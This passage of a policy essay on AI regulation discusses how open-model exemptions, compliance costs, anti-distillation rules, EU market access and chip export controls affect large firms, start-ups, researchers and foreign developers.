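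Open Future's plan exempts research and the release of open models. This protects open research, but a company that trained and released an open model would pay only if it also sold access in Europe. A Chinese developer could publish a model for free and owe nothing, while a European company that sold access to that model would have to pay.

Disclosure and audits have fixed costs that are small for Google and large for a start-up, so regulators could limit the strictest duties to the largest developers. Rules against distillation help the companies with the strongest models by closing off one of the cheapest ways for competitors to catch up, and they could also stop university researchers from training small models on those companies' outputs.

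All these rules also constrain compliant developers more than others. Sastry and colleagues worry that restrictions on information will put law-abiding and domestic companies at a disadvantage while foreign or criminal ones ignore the rules. The EU can deny a company access to its market, which matters a great deal to OpenAI but very little to a developer with no European customers. Export controls on chips can constrain such a developer as long as it has to buy chips from abroad.
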